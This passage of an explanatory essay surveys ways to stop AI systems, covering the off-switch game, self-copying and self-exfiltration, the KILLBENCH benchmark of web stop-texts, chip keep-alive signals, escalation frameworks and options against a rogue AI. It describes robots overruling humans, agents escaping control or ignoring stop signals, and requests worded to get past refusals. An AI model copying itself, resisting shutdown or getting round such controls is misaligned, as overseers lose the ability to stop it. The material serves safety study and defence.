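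But writing a rule doesn't guarantee that training will make a model follow it. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's comparable document for its Claude models, warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals. Microsoft's code covers only the company's in-house models, and someone who obtained a model's weights could retrain it to ignore the rule.

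A model that stops for anyone who tells it to would be easy to disable, because a competitor could put the instruction on a web page the model reads. The model would need a way to recognise its operator, such as a separate command channel that web pages and customers can't write to. Even then, a trained willingness to stop is best used to supplement outside controls. It can help an agent leave its work in good order before separate software ends the process.

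### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines whether an AI could have a reason of its own to let people switch it off. It models the question as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

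Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

A faultless human would allow every good action and block every bad one, so the bad cases would be worth 0 instead of −10. Deferring to that human is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch in human hands. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The human then allows only a share 1 − *e* of the good actions and lets through a share *e* of the bad ones, so deferring is worth

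0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.3 × *e* × (−10) = 7 − 10*e*.

Deferring is worth more than 4 only when *e*, the human's error rate, is below 0.3. If the human errs 40% of the time, deferring is worth 3, so the robot does better by acting without permission.

The limit depends on how sure the robot is. If the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is more than one half, the same calculation shows that deferring wins only while *e* is below 1 − *p*:

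| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Highest human error rate at which deferring wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 − 10*e* | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |

In this game, a robot lets a human stop it because it is uncertain about its goal. If a designer gives it a fixed goal and complete confidence in that goal, it has no reason to defer to a human who sometimes makes mistakes. Misplaced confidence is especially dangerous, because a robot that is 99% sure and wrong would overrule a human who is right 95% of the time.

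The result assumes that the robot cares only about the human's interests, that it estimates the probabilities correctly, that the human sees the proposal in time to judge it, and that the switch works. It also assumes no loss from waiting. If waiting for the human reduced the payoff by 1, the limit in the first example would fall from 30% to 20%. A busy operator can easily take long enough to answer for the delay to matter.

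Today's language models don't fit these assumptions. Developers train them to predict text and then to give responses that score well. This training does not give them the aim of serving the human, or a procedure for comparing the value of acting with the value of deferring. A model may accept a stop because its training rewarded similar behaviour, but it may behave differently in a situation the training did not cover. The game therefore can't predict whether a particular model will let its operator shut it down, though it does give a reason to build a different kind of system, one that stays uncertain about what people want.

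### Copies that nobody responsible controls

Even an obedient model is hard to stop if the people who want to stop it don't control the computer it runs on. This can happen when a developer releases the model's weights, someone steals them, or the model copies itself to another computer.

The developer of an open-weight model can't stop the copies that other people run, though those people can. A thief can run a closed model's stolen weights just as freely and has good reason to hide the copy's location. In self-copying, an agent puts a working copy of its own model on another machine, so there may be no one who intended the copy to exist or knows it needs stopping.

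The stop controls inside the original operator's system can't reach any of these copies, so other parties have to act. A cloud host can shut down a rented machine, a website or payment firm can refuse the agent's requests, and the owner of a hijacked computer can wipe it. Each has to notice the problem first, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

A fast response matters most when a model can copy itself. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", during which a capable system has gained independence but still relies on computers that people can identify. Once it has set up spare copies elsewhere, shutting down one site no longer ends the incident. A model too large for ordinary computers can run in fewer places, which helps defenders somewhat, but a group of smaller agents spread over many devices could be hard to remove even if none were very capable.

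### Text on websites as a stop signal

A website owner facing someone else's malicious agent controls at least the pages the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on those pages can make an agent stop. A 2026 revision covers newer models.

KILLBENCH has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, misinformation, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. Lee and colleagues worded the requests to get past a model's refusals and ran them on seven websites in a closed test environment. They used four kinds of agent: an ordinary one, one that also reads images, one with instructions to ignore stop signals, and one whose model had lost its safety training. The first three ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. The fourth used the most popular "uncensored" version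 of Qwen3.5 on Hugging Face, which shows that developers have little control over how others change and use a model once its weights are public.

The stop text always appeared on the second page the agent visited, so every agent that had not already refused the request saw it. Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of stop text. They also gave 250 harmless tasks to GPT-5.2 to see whether the text would stop legitimate agents too.

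| Kind of text | Malicious runs halted on first sight, on average | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No stop text | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, a text found by automated trial and error | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters found by mathematical optimisation | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The halt rates, which leave out runs in which the model refused before it saw the text, vary widely. AutoGuard halted 98% of runs by the image-reading agent on Grok-4.3, but the average across all four kinds of text was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4. Anyone who sets up an agent to do harm can quickly add instructions to ignore stop signals. When the agent had such instructions, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16% and the direct command's to 8%.

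AutoGuard halted 39% of runs by the agent without safety training and the direct command halted 36%, more than one might expect. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing a model's safety training changes how it treats requests from its user but has little effect on how it responds to web content. The legal warning halted almost none of the runs, presumably because removing the training also removed the respect for the law it had taught.

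The main argument against using these texts widely is that they also stop harmless tasks. The direct command stopped nearly every agent that read it, whatever the agent was doing. AutoGuard was more selective, but it still prevented almost three quarters of the harmless tasks that GPT-5.2 would otherwise have completed. The shop could limit the damage by placing such text only on sensitive pages, such as those for exporting customer records. But on those pages it could instead require a login or refuse the request, and neither measure depends on the agent's cooperation.

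Real success rates would be lower than those in KILLBENCH, because an agent may never visit the right page or may drop the text before it reaches the model. If AutoGuard reached only half the agents, a 47% halt rate would become about 24%. The benchmark also counts stops without measuring how much harm they prevented, and each result comes from a single run of the test set.

A more lasting difficulty is that the texts work because agents follow instructions they find on web pages, a weakness that attackers also use to hijack agents. Developers are trying to remove this weakness, and the more they succeed, the less effect a halt message from a third party will have. Lee and colleagues regard the texts as a stopgap until websites and agents share an authenticated channel for stating what an agent may do. Respectable agents would use such a channel, but the operator of a malicious agent would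 have no reason to.

### Keep-alive signals in chips

A model can be controlled through the chips it runs on, regardless of what it reads. Mark Nitzberg described to Hall a keep-alive message that "the authorities" would send to each data-centre chip.

One possible design would store a public cryptographic key in the chip at the factory. Every minute, the authority would send a short message signed with the matching private key. The message would include the chip's identity and a number that rises each time, so that nobody could replay an old message. The chip would restart its countdown after verifying the signature, and would stop computing if the countdown reached zero. No software on the machine, including an AI agent, could produce a valid message without the private key.

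Gruetzemacher proposes something similar for autonomous robots, which would need regular cryptographic permission from human-controlled infrastructure to keep operating. The hardware would enforce this so that software could not override it. He also wants automatic stop controls to fail closed, and a keep-alive signal meets that requirement because the robot stops if the signal is lost.

This control has large gaps. It doesn't affect chips already in use or devices built without it. The chip also can't identify which model it is running, so withholding the signal stops everything on that chip, including a hospital's software. The authority must also know where the unwanted copy is. Otherwise, it can only stop the chips in whole regions or every chip that has the feature.

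Whoever controls the signal also gains a great deal of power. A government could use it to cut off a foreign country's data centres, or a company that had displeased it, without issuing an order that anyone could appeal. A chip maker with the key could threaten customers in a commercial dispute. An attacker could cause an outage without the key by blocking the signal, and someone who stole the key could keep a dangerous system running after the authorities had decided to stop it.

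Splitting the key among several holders would reduce some of these risks, but it involves a trade-off. Suppose there are five holders, each in a different institution, and a chip keeps running only if enough of them sign:

| Signatures needed to keep running | Holders who must refuse to cause a stop | Stolen keys needed to defeat a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

If all five holders must sign to keep the data centre running, any one of them can switch it off by refusing, but if one signature is enough, a thief who steals a single key can keep it on. Requiring three signatures is a reasonable compromise, provided the holders are independent, since three ministries of one government would give little protection against that government.

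The length of the countdown involves a similar trade-off. A chip that tolerates a day without messages would keep running through most network faults and many attacks, but also for up to a day after a decision to stop it. A one-minute countdown would stop the chip quickly, but a brief network fault would cause a mass outage. A countdown of a few hours might suit ordinary business computing, with faster controls elsewhere for emergencies.

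### Circuit breakers and escalation

These tools each work on one website or one set of chips. Gruetzemacher's framework, released in May 2026, covers incidents too large for them to handle. It uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition is much narrower than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act.

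Gruetzemacher recommends preventing situations in which regaining control would be impossible. For example, every large power station could keep a manual shutdown that nobody can bypass through a computer. If control can still be regained, the response depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

People can also lose control by accident, without any system trying to escape. For example, many trading agents might react to one another too fast for people to intervene, as in a stock market flash crash. Gruetzemacher proposes a circuit breaker, an automatic control that separates the systems when activity passes a set limit and that people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have such controls, so he expects this part of the plan to meet little political resistance.

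In an adversarial case, an AI system is deliberately working against human control and will adapt to whatever people do. Here Gruetzemacher recommends escalation: a planned series of increasingly severe measures, with more senior officials authorising each step. Each measure stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. Both kinds of response have three severity classes:

| Class | Extent of the measures | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
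|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against them |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, an international response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

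Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers a poor fit for most Class 2 measures, because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

Once the systems are contained, responders need to remove the threat before relaxing containment, or the incident will resume. The shop's agent stayed off after payments had returned to normal speed for this reason, though the stakes there were far lower. After an accident, removing the threat may only require switching off whatever let the systems coordinate. An adversarial system might have left dormant copies on ordinary devices, ready to start once the networks return. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a "safe mode" first, so that they can be checked. If responders can't be sure they have removed every copy, they could replace the affected equipment or leave some of it disconnected for good.

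The framework is clearest about what to do once people know which kind of incident they face, but they may not know for some time. Anthropic, for example, changed its explanation of its models' break-ins between July and September 2026. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and acknowledges that telling the two kinds of incident apart needs more work. Until people can tell them apart, it would be safer to combine the two approaches: stopping automatically, as for an accident, and resetting only after people have ruled out an adversary.

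Gradual escalation can lose time, as it could with the shop's agent, and an adaptive system can use that time to spread. In the self-exfiltration window, a strong measure at a single data centre is likely to do less harm overall than a week of gradually stronger measures. Class 0 includes shutting down an entire facility, and a company could authorise its duty engineer to do this without waiting for the lower steps to fail.

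### Why stopping a system everywhere is close to impossible

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an AI system that has copied itself around the world and threatens many lives. It examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, and finds that none looks reliable.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings provide considerable shielding, and a metal-sided building without windows reduces the field to about a tenth of its strength. Nobody could know in advance how much equipment would fail. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations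 for a first strike and respond with their own nuclear weapons. Vermeer points out that if the authorities know which data centres matter, they can cut the power there instead.

The second option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the copies to spread and coordinate. The internet has no central switch. Its traffic runs through networks owned by many companies in many countries, and the United States would need nearly all the largest ones to act at the same moment. The United States has more influence over the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its main servers have their headquarters there. But stored copies of the address records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disconnecting the cables would take thousands of people at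 hundreds of sites, and satellites and private links would still work.

Even a complete internet shutdown would leave every copy running where it was. People would then have to find and remove those copies without the internet to help them coordinate.

Vermeer's third option is to use AI against AI. One kind of program would spread widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Another, which he calls a hunter/killer AI, would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them. He considers these relatively more promising but highly speculative. Tight restrictions might cause a hunter to lose to an unrestricted opponent, but without them it could become a second problem. The hunter's operators could give it whole data centres, an advantage over a rogue system limited to the computers it could take over.

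Deleting every copy of a model is also hard once it has spread to many machines. Suppose there are copies on 100 machines, and each machine's owner has a 95% chance of finding and deleting the copy. If the owners succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 100 copies are deleted is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Raising each owner's chance to 99.9% raises the overall chance to about 90%, but with 1,000 machines it falls to about 37%. If a surviving copy can spread again, deleting almost all of them only delays the spread.

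### The damage from drastic measures

The side effects of these measures could be as harmful as the incident itself. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital networks for days could break supply chains, and that shutting down power and production could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He therefore proposes that the threshold for each class of containment roughly match the damage it would do.

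That threshold should also account for the chance that the measure fails. Suppose an incident would cause $10 trillion of damage if nothing stopped it, and a network shutdown would cause $1 trillion whether or not it worked. If the shutdown were certain to work, it would be worthwhile on average whenever the incident was more than 10% likely to be real. If the shutdown had a 20% chance of working, the incident would have to be more than 50% likely to be real. If it had a 10% chance or less, it would not be worthwhile even if the incident were certainly real. Vermeer's doubts about effectiveness therefore weaken the case for global measures as much as the side effects do. The calculation doesn't apply if the alternative is human extinction, because no sum of money represents that loss, but a measure that probably won't work and severely limits people's ability to respond is a poor choice even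 then.

Preparation can make it easier to stop such a model. Gruetzemacher recommends food reserves, secure medical supplies and spare power capacity, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown that the public can survive. Vermeer recommends agreeing on plans with other countries and companies beforehand, so that many local and national stops can happen quickly instead of one global measure. Governments can also rehearse the decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants acted as senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

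Vermeer told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen up to September 2026, and the record supports that view. OpenAI and Anthropic ended their tests on systems they controlled, Hugging Face removed the agents from its own servers, and nobody had to disconnect a country or a power grid. But the models in those incidents ran on their developers' machines or under arrangements the developers could end, so they provide little evidence of how well local stops would work against a stolen or self-copied model whose location nobody knew.
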